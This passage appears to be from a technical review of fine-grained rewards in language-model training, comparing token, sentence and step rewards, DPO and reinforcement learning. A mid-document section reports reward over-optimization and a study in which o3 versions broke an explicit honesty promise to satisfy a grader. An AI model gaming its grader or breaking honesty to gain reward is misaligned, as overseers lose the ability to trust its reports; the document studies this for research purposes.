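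Finer rewards help partly because of how PPO estimates advantages. With common settings, a later reward's weight in a token's advantage estimate falls by about 5% for each token in between, so a reward at the end of the text has only 36% of its full weight for a token 20 places earlier. A reward on the token itself has its full weight. An accurate value model would compensate, because its prediction would change as soon as the token appeared, but value models are seldom that accurate early in training.

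On summaries of Reddit posts, the method scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference text), compared with 0.262 for PPO with whole-answer rewards. On four tests of Python programming, it solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for PPO. It scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions, where PPO scored 32.4.

Labeling more tokens made the results worse. GPT-4o selected spans that covered about 30% of the tokens in the summaries. When the researchers labeled about 70% instead, many of the additional labels were on function words such as "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L dropped to 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

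Having GPT-4o explain its judgment before marking spans also helped. Without this step, the trained model solved 59.2% of the programming problems, fewer than the original Llama's 61.1%.

The reward model was inaccurate on individual tokens. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens it called bad were bad according to GPT-4o, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as bad. Policies can evidently improve even with rewards this noisy, so human marks that are individually unreliable may also be useful. But GPT-4o supplied the original labels, and its errors may differ from those of tired or inattentive people.

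### Step labels in mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the final result. Mathematical solutions are already divided into steps, so annotators don't have to decide where each step begins and ends, and they can often agree on the first wrong one.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on step labels, using grade-school word problems. The two methods produced similar shares of wrong answers, but training on final answers needed fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that approximated them. Their best system cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

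Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to harder, competition-style problems. Annotators rated each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. The researchers then had a model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72%. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so the results only show how well the reward models select solutions.

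Later experiments that did use process rewards for reinforcement learning had less favorable results. Wang and colleagues found that a process reward model combined with PPO did slightly worse than whole-answer rewards on both summaries (0.254 against 0.262) and programming (60.3% against 62.5%). DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts, because steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether they are right, and the policy may exploit the reward model.

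Reward models trained on step labels are still better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scores 78.3. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a score of 44.9 for the best 8-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. The difference in size explains an unknown part of this gap. The smaller model does fairly well on grade-school problems, scoring 68.9 to the larger model's 87.3, but on the hardest olympiad-level set it scores 28.3 to the larger model's 71.1.

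### Scores learned from judgments of whole answers

Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, obtained the smaller model's step scores without using step labels. An ordinary reward model produces a number at every token, but training uses only the last number, and the others are close to noise. When Nikulkov used such models to compare two answers based on only the first half of each, most identified the better answer about half the time.

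The new method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, trains the number at each token to predict the final score. Write rₖ for the reward model's output after token k and r_K for its output at the end. The loss is

L = L_BT + 0.01 Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)² + 0.1 Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)²

where L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the sums cover both answers in a pair. In each squared term, training moves only the earlier output toward the later one. The best prediction under a squared loss is the average. If answers that begin in a certain way end with scores of 3 half the time and −1 half the time, the output at that point should be 1.

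This makes the reward model a value function, and the change in its output from one token to the next estimates the second token's advantage. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has 10 where it should have 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The values are estimates for continuations written by whoever wrote the training answers, so they can become inaccurate as the policy changes.

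With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half-finished answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. Nikulkov also tested the token scores inside a DPO model, which Rafailov and colleagues had analyzed. With a model of the same size, those scores were 78.3% accurate on half-finished answers but only 82.6% accurate on complete ones.

Better token scores did not produce a better policy, however. A language model judge rated the policy trained with the new method better in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy better in 34.3%. The new method's benefit was that one frozen model could serve as both reward model and value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

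Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that single tokens are too small to score because most have no clear meaning on their own. Their reward model also learns from preferences between whole answers. It scores each sentence by how much the reward model's output changes from the start of the sentence to the end, then adds up these scores using learned weights. The weights are essential because, if they were equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel and only the score of the finished answer would remain.

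On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, this model was 2.7% more accurate than a whole-answer model, with the largest gains in reasoning. The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with each kind of reward and had a language model compare their answers. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy trained with sentence scores. The last column corrects for such judges' tendency to favor long answers.

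| Compared with a policy trained on | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer scores | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token scores | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence scores taken from an ordinary whole-answer model | 76.5% | 59.5% |

After the correction, sentence scores clearly beat token scores, but their 1.4-point lead over whole-answer scores could be due to chance with 805 test prompts. The last row is consistent with Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models are unreliable on unfinished text. A developer can't get useful sentence rewards just by running an existing reward model on each partial answer.

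### Do finer rewards reduce exploitation?

When a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward model, its score can keep rising while the quality of its text falls, a problem called reward over-optimization. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiments, policies with a very weak KL penalty wrote nearly the same misspelled complaint about different posts, often with a plea to change some "policy". The reward model gave these summaries high scores, but people would have rejected them at once.

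Finer rewards might help because the reward model can check for specific faults, which are easier to judge. They also give the policy more scores to raise, and Wu and colleagues showed the danger of this by removing one of their three reward models at a time. The percentages and completeness scores in the table come from the reward models themselves.

| Rewards used in training | Relevant clauses | Accurate sentences | Completeness | Average length |
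|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No accuracy reward | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers when it was trained without the relevance reward. Without the accuracy reward, it gave short answers that ignored the passages and included made-up facts. Each reward model kept the policy from exploiting the others, so a fault that no reward model covers is likely to get worse.

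Adding these rewards together also encourages padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with a single clause earns +0.5 for accuracy and −0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2 before the KL penalty. Lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 raises the gain to 0.3, and raising the weight to 0.4 lowers it to 0.1. Accordingly, answers were almost 50% longer with the lowest relevance weight than with the highest.

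Yoon and colleagues observed both incentives that summing token marks creates. Their policy wrote longer answers with only the positive rewards and shorter answers with only the negative ones. Using both kept the length stable in their experiment, but the two incentives may not balance in other experiments.

Rewards based on changes in a score don't have this flaw. In the toxicity experiment, a harmless extra sentence left the score where it was and earned nothing. A policy can still exploit the detector's mistakes about the finished text, but dividing the reward into sentences adds no new way to do so. The main risk therefore comes from summing separate verdicts, not from scoring small units as such. (Even rewards based on changes still credit early tokens for what happens later, if the algorithm looks ahead, which is what MONA is meant to prevent.)

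A policy may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce it, whatever the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

To tell them apart, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

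The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

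The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji reports trying the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect.

Researchers are also developing theories of how such traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse enough.

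That hypothesis doesn't address how finely a reward divides the text. Sentence scores could make guessing what the grader rewards less useful, because they show the policy which sentences to change. But they could also give the policy more information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues' test could help settle this if researchers applied it to two policies trained on the same tasks with the same reward model, one receiving a single final score and the other receiving that score divided among its sentences.

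## Experiments comparing likelihood training with reinforcement learning

A reward model can score any number of new texts, but all its information comes from people's judgments and the language model it was initialized from. Likelihood training can use the same judgments and starting model directly, yet training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning usually works better. OpenAI's 2020 experiment couldn't explain why, because its two models differed in both data and training method. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues used the same preferences for both methods and looked for the cause of the remaining difference.

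### Why the two routes should end in the same place

According to the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, no calculation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced the data. Fitting a reward model is such a calculation, so the reward model can at best preserve the information in the preferences. Sampling new summaries from the policy adds no information either, because the reward model labels them rather than a person.

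Swamy and colleagues proved a more exact version. DPO treats a policy as a reward model that scores a text by summing its tokens' log-probabilities. They call this a local reward model. The ordinary kind, which takes the finished text as input and outputs one number, is a global reward model. If local and global models can represent exactly the same reward functions and every optimization reaches its true optimum, then reinforcement learning against a global reward model produces the same policy as direct training on the preferences. The theorem holds for any preference dataset, but with a KL penalty toward the starting model, it also assumes that the network can represent the best possible policy.

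Suppose a model can write only two summaries, A and B, and starts by writing each half the time. Annotators prefer A in 80% of comparisons, so under the Bradley-Terry formula A's reward is higher than B's by log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalized objective writes A four times as often as B, or 80% of the time. Direct training with DPO sets log [π(A)/π(B)] to the same 1.39, so the model also writes A 80% of the time.

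### The summarization experiments

The two routes gave different results in practice. Swamy and colleagues used OpenAI's Reddit data and Pythia, a family of open models. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised model and learned from the same human preferences. They used DPO on both routes so that the loss was the same. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair.

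The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to the human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
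| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the supervised model had a win rate about 6 points higher than one pass of offline DPO at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. For the smaller model, online DPO after offline DPO also beat two offline passes, by 7 points. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but online DPO did better in all three comparisons. An earlier version of the paper reports a gap of 10 to 12 points that stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the preferences.

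These experiments are narrower than a test of reinforcement learning in general. Neither method used a policy gradient algorithm such as PPO, and the policy generated its samples in one batch before each round of training rather than continuously as it changed. The result favors using a reward model and fresh samples over training directly on the same preferences. Because those preferences were for whole summaries, the experiments don't show how training directly on token labels would have compared.

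### Six explanations

Since theory and experiment disagree, at least one assumption of the theorem must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap.

The policy's own samples might be valuable in themselves, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Swamy and colleagues object that the samples contain no new human judgments, and that a developer with a reward model could in theory calculate the best policy backward from the end of the text without sampling. This is the weakest of their replies, because the calculation would have to cover every possible text, and samples can make it practical to find a good policy even if they add no information.

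Another possibility is that offline DPO can't enforce the KL penalty properly, since it compares the policy with the starting model only on texts in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but other researchers had added a full KL penalty to DPO and closed only part of it.

Extra samples may make optimization easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. To test this, the researchers trained with online DPO on pairs from nearly three times as many posts. The win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%.

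A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy does. OpenAI's preferences compare summaries from many models, so to test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO trained on this dataset won 56.8% of comparisons, and adding a round of online DPO still raised the win rate to 65.2%.

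In the same test, online DPO from the supervised model reached 58.8%, only 2 points above offline DPO, compared with a gap of 6.4 points on the original data. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising, since both methods were now training on the supervised model's own summaries and only the source of the labels differed. But it suggests much of the original gap came from whose summaries the policy trained on. The change of labeler makes the two gaps hard to compare exactly, but the result supports nostalgebraist's idea of having annotators judge the model's own output.

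The experiments confirmed the fifth explanation, that global reward models generalize better than policies. On held-out preferences, the 1.4-billion-parameter global model had a likelihood score of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a local model and 0.526 for DPO. The global model was also best at picking good summaries from a large set of samples. These results don't explain why networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

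### Why a judge can be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to learn to judge an answer than to produce one. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a route should reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a model that finds routes has to learn which way to turn at every point.

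Even if the same network can represent both the reward model and the policy, neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A limited set of preferences can therefore be enough to train a good reward model. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best according to some simple reward model, while direct training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, the two-stage method is equivalent to likelihood training restricted to the smaller set of policies. They don't know of another practical way to impose this restriction.

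DPO avoids the reinforcement learning algorithm, but its token scores still have to include the consequences of each token. A judge can check a proof once it is finished, but when a policy chooses between "Suppose not" and another opening, its probabilities must already reflect how the proof is likely to turn out. Action values are easy to convert into a policy, but converting a reward for finished texts into action values requires solving the reinforcement learning problem.

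For summaries, the reward model seems to be simpler than the policy. When the researchers used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, a small reward model did nearly as well as a large one, even when a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries. Making the policy larger improved the summaries.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

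- They reduced the task to two-word summaries. With so few tokens, there is little to plan, and a score for each possible answer almost amounts to a policy. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, the measure of overlap with a reference summary, without showing the models the reference. To judge perfectly, a model would have to know the reference, and it could then simply write it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354, while a second offline pass reached 0.358.

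Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with other explanations. Two-word summaries leave any method less room to improve, and a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would give online training bad labels, whatever the reason online training usually does better.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarizes a related theorem by Setlur and colleagues, which compares imitating experts with using a learned verifier. When experts solve problems in varied ways, the shortfall in reward from imitating them shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, while the shortfall with a learned verifier shrinks as 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the shortfall falls at best to a tenth of its size with imitation and to a hundredth with a verifier. Both shortfalls eventually vanish, and Swamy and colleagues likewise expect a reward model's advantage to disappear with unlimited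 preference data.

The most relevant case for token labels is a horizon of one, where a token can be judged without regard to later tokens. A softmax then turns the judge's scores into a policy, so there is no gap to exploit. This is close to nostalgebraist's view of "Canada". Under the hypothesis, reinforcement learning has an advantage for a proof's opening or a summary's overall structure, where the writer has to anticipate what follows.

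### Samples from the current policy

Reinforcement learning usually combines samples from the current policy, penalties for bad samples and an objective defined on the whole text. A developer can use any one of these without the others.

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of where the training samples come from. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators to relabel four public datasets, including OpenAI's summaries. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they used the labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled the policy's own samples. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, which resembles DPO's. The online policy generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the supervised model, and its best performance was higher on all four datasets. Inaccurate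 labels can't explain the offline policy's disadvantage, because it was trained on the large model's labels, while the online policy was trained on the smaller model's imperfect approximation of them.

The researchers then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but came close to the online policy on the fourth, Chat Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm. The samples evidently need to come from a policy similar to the current one, but it doesn't have to be the current version itself.

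The judge's simplicity alone is a hard way to explain this result. The shuffled pairs had the same texts and the same labels from the same learned judge, so the policy could in principle have inferred the same simple preferences from them. Shuffling changed how closely each pair matched what the policy was writing at the time it trained on that pair.

Tang and colleagues also tried offline training on better text. They sampled pairs from a finished online policy, which wrote very well, and had the large preference model label them. Training on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model. Data resembling the starting policy's own output did help. Careful human judgments of excellent answers may therefore be less useful than judgments of the mediocre answers the model currently writes.

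The offline policies did learn their training objective. Used as classifiers, they picked the better text in 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online policies did so in less than half. Yet the online policies wrote better text. A model can learn to rank two texts it would rarely write without improving the ones it does write.

### Forgetting and learning from bad examples

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage a model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task while hardly changing its older abilities, whereas similar improvements from supervised fine-tuning came with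 substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO for reinforcement learning, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the others. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own samples and penalizes wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, they trained the model on science questions in four ways.

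| Method | Trains on its own samples | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |
| SimPO, an offline preference method | No | Yes | High |

The source of the samples affected how much the model forgot, but the penalties did not. This contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning but attributed this to the negative examples. The four-way test covers only one task and one model, so it doesn't settle the disagreement for other settings.

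1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, so it amounts to sampling from the model, discarding the wrong answers and running likelihood training on the rest. Likelihood training can therefore have the same advantage as GRPO if the model generates its own training text.

Filtering out a model's wrong answers makes it always right while changing its output distribution as little as possible. Suppose a model has to name any even digit. At first it answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 19%, "8" 1%, and an odd digit 20%. Discarding the odd answers and rescaling gives "4" 75%, "2" 24% and "8" 1%. The KL divergence from the original distribution is −log 0.8 = 0.22, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. A supervised dataset in which every answer is "8" is equally correct, but training the model to match it gives a divergence of log 100 = 4.6.

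Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar task, in which a small network classified images of digits as even or odd and any label of the right parity counted as correct. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the output of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so the algorithm made little difference when the training data was right.

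A theorem from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also limits what bad examples can contribute. A method called SPIN treats human texts as good and the model's own samples as bad. Swamy and colleagues showed that a linear version of SPIN gives the same average update as supervised fine-tuning on the human texts. The average gradient over the model's own samples is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

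so pushing all of them down equally has no effect on average. The samples become useful when someone judges which are better. Token marks provide this information, although in Training with Annotations, too, penalizing the marked errors produced only part of the improvement.

**Generalization.** Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside the training distribution, including *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu and colleagues (2025). But in such experiments, a verifier checks the model's answers during training, which adds information that a fixed set of examples lacks. The studies therefore don't compare two uses of the same data. Neither do the forgetting experiments, in which GRPO's rewards depended on whether each new answer was correct.

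Some of the weakness of supervised fine-tuning may also come from its loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) attributes the method's limited generalization to the negative log-likelihood, which is a good choice for training from scratch but less suited to fine-tuning, where the model has already learned much of what it needs and the examples can be long and noisy. If another supervised loss generalizes better, comparisons that use only the standard one overstate the need for reinforcement learning.

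### Exposure bias

The usual theoretical argument for training a model on its own output is exposure bias, the distributional shift that OpenAI's researchers cited in 2020. After an early mistake, the model has to continue text unlike its training text, which makes another mistake more likely.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token of a 200-token answer. If errors don't affect later tokens, the average answer has 0.2 bad tokens. If the first error makes every later token bad too, the average is about 19. In the worst case, the expected number of bad tokens under imitation grows with the square of the answer's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that this growth can be linear instead if the learner produces its own sequences and an expert labels the situations it reaches.

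Their remedy, DAgger, uses supervised learning. An expert shows the learner what to do after its mistakes, and no reward is needed. A person who replaces "Canada" with "France" in the model's own text provides much the same kind of label. As nostalgebraist argued, labels on the model's own samples can therefore address the problem without reinforcement learning.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that exposure bias explains the advantage of reinforcement learning in language models. A language model can't delete a token, so it can't undo an error the way a driver can steer back from the edge of the road. After "Paris, the capital of Canada", no continuation makes the text correct. The model could still add a correction, which may be enough to get the final answer right in a long chain of reasoning. For a short summary, preventing the error is more useful than practicing recovery from it.

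### When reasoning comes between the question and the answer

Likelihood training has a different problem when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose the training data contains a question and its correct answer but no worked solution. The probability that the model gives that answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is far too many to add up. A developer can sample some chains and check their answers, but can't differentiate through the random sampling.

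Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper, argue that this obstacle is why developers use reinforcement learning here, and that likelihood would be the better objective. Let p be the probability of a correct answer to a given question. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer follows the gradient ∇p, while likelihood training would follow

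∇ log p = ∇p / p

Likelihood training and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction on any single question, but they weight questions differently. Likelihood training multiplies the gradient by 100 for a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and by 2 for one it answers correctly half the time. Reinforcement learning gives both a weight of 1, so hard questions have relatively little influence on its updates.

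They also showed that ∇ log p is the average gradient of the log-probability of successful chains of reasoning. Their method, MaxRL, estimates it by sampling N chains and dividing the sum of the successful chains' gradients by the number of successes. The basic reinforcement learning estimate divides the same sum by N. When no chain succeeds, MaxRL makes no update. On average, its weight for a question is

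[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p

For p = 0.01, this is 1 with one sample, about 15 with 16 samples, and almost exactly 100 with 1,024. More sampling therefore moves the objective itself from reinforcement learning toward likelihood training.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard image classification task where the likelihood can be calculated exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary likelihood training. Basic reinforcement learning made almost no progress, even with 1,024 samples per image, because the untrained network was rarely right. MaxRL also did better than GRPO in mathematics, where exact likelihood training is impossible. Training on such tasks requires sampling and checking answers, but it doesn't have to maximize the average reward.

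Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, combined the two approaches differently. Their model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to a reference answer. One part of the gradient is ordinary likelihood training on the reference answer, given the reasoning. The other is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, which makes a chain of reasoning more probable if it helps the model predict that answer.

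On mathematical problems with short answers, rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers. It also worked for long answers, where rewarding exact matches fails. If a model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. The answer's log-probability, about −10.5, still rises when reasoning makes the answer slightly more likely.

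For long answers, however, the method only matched supervised fine-tuning without reasoning. The chains of reasoning became very short early in training and stayed short. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues forced the model to keep its chains of reasoning, it performed worse. Their long-form data included proofs as well as general instructions, so a task that seems to require planning doesn't necessarily benefit from reinforcement learning. The reward also has to favor useful plans, and a reward based on similarity to one reference answer may not do that.

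### When better labels are not enough

Reinforcement learning keeps its advantage when the correct label for a token would depend on what the model does next. For example, a proof may have two sound openings, and the better choice is the one the model is more likely to complete correctly. Automatic checks on the model's new attempts show which opening that is, and the results stay current as the model improves. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap between reinforcement learning and likelihood training on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents, but they tested only short summaries.

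A reward model can also have an advantage when data is scarce, even if the labels are perfectly accurate. A policy trained on a thousand perfectly labeled texts must still generalize to situations those texts don't cover. If judging text is simpler than writing it, a reward model can learn more from the same texts and then apply what it learned to new samples. More labels would reduce this advantage, but the 92,900 preferences in the summarization experiments were not enough to remove it.

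There is much less reason to expect reinforcement learning to outperform likelihood training when the faults are local and people label samples from a recent version of the policy. The labels then address the model's actual mistakes, and writing the output requires no planning beyond what is needed to judge it. Reinforcement learning also adds little when judging requires knowing the answer, as with ROUGE-L, or when supervised examples already resemble the model's own correct output.

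Between these cases, a developer may only need fresh samples. The model can write new answers, people or a reward model can select the good ones, and the developer can then use likelihood training on those. The closest test with marks on parts of a text is the image-description experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which direct training roughly matched selection by a reward model. Most of the faults in that experiment were false statements about an image, and one would expect direct training to do well on such faults.

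## What reinforcement learning costs, and what token-by-token teaching saves

Reinforcement learning has three main drawbacks. The model has to write all of its own training texts, each text provides very little information about what the developer wants, and training can become unstable. A teacher that grades every token could reduce all three. In the 2020 proposal the teacher was a human annotator, but developers now often use another language model or a second copy of the model they are training.

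### Compute, information and instability

Likelihood training uses text that already exists, so a model can process all the tokens in that text at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write the text, one token after another. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of newer training methods for mathematical reasoning, describes a comparison in which GRPO sampled 8 answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. The model could write 128,000 tokens about one problem and receive eight right-or-wrong scores.

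These verdicts carry the least information when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, a verdict carries on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers are wrong. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups are like this.

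Rare successes also make the updates erratic, which is one source of instability. Another is a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples, because the updates are calculated as if the two were the same. Developers often generate samples with faster software than they use for training, and the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, corrected for such a mismatch by weighting samples by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a limit.

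Training can also narrow what a model writes, because each update that favors one correct answer takes probability from other correct answers. Robert and Qader cite a formula by Cui and colleagues, R = −a·exp(H) + b, which relates a model's score R to its entropy H, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. In this formula, the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero.

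### How much a reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less a model can learn from rewards than from ordinary text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and the preceding text reduces it to about 3 for a model well into pretraining. A success-or-failure reward gives at most 1 bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task), and an episode may take 10,000 tokens for a math problem or a million for a long software task. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

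Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has 3 bits of storage for each training token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by John Schulman, weakens this check by citing evidence that networks store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave 0.2 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would provide 2,000 times as much information per token as a reward given after 10,000 tokens.

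Schulman derives the limit of about 1 bit for policy gradient methods. In the basic version, the update from one episode is the gradient of the text's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. The gradient depends only on the text, which the policy would have been just as likely to write if the developer had a different goal, so only the advantage depends on that goal. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the goal, however long the text and however large the model. *LoRA Without Regret* notes that the limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that also train the model to predict its observations.

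If rewards carry so little information, a very small change to the model should be enough to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a way to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, these added matrices have 3 million parameters in total for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

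In Schulman's experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. With 10,000 problems and 32 samples per problem, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, far less than the adapter could hold. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning as they ran out of capacity.

Morris and colleagues went much further, training only a short list of numbers that determined how fixed random matrices were combined and that all the layers could share. With 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

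The 15-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. In another of their experiments, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on these problems before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the format of the answers. Format is unlikely to explain all of it, because the average over six math benchmarks in the second experiment rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training every parameter.

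The size of the final update also doesn't show how much information training used. The grade-school run had 7,500 problems, four samples of each and three passes, so it took at most 90,000 bits of reward to find a 208-bit update. Llama models improved less than Qwen models with such small updates, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

### Bits in human labels

The same calculation applies to human feedback. Take an answer of 200 tokens.

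- A comparison with another answer has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most 1 bit.
- If exactly one token is wrong and the annotator marks it, the mark picks out one of 200 positions and gives up to log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits.
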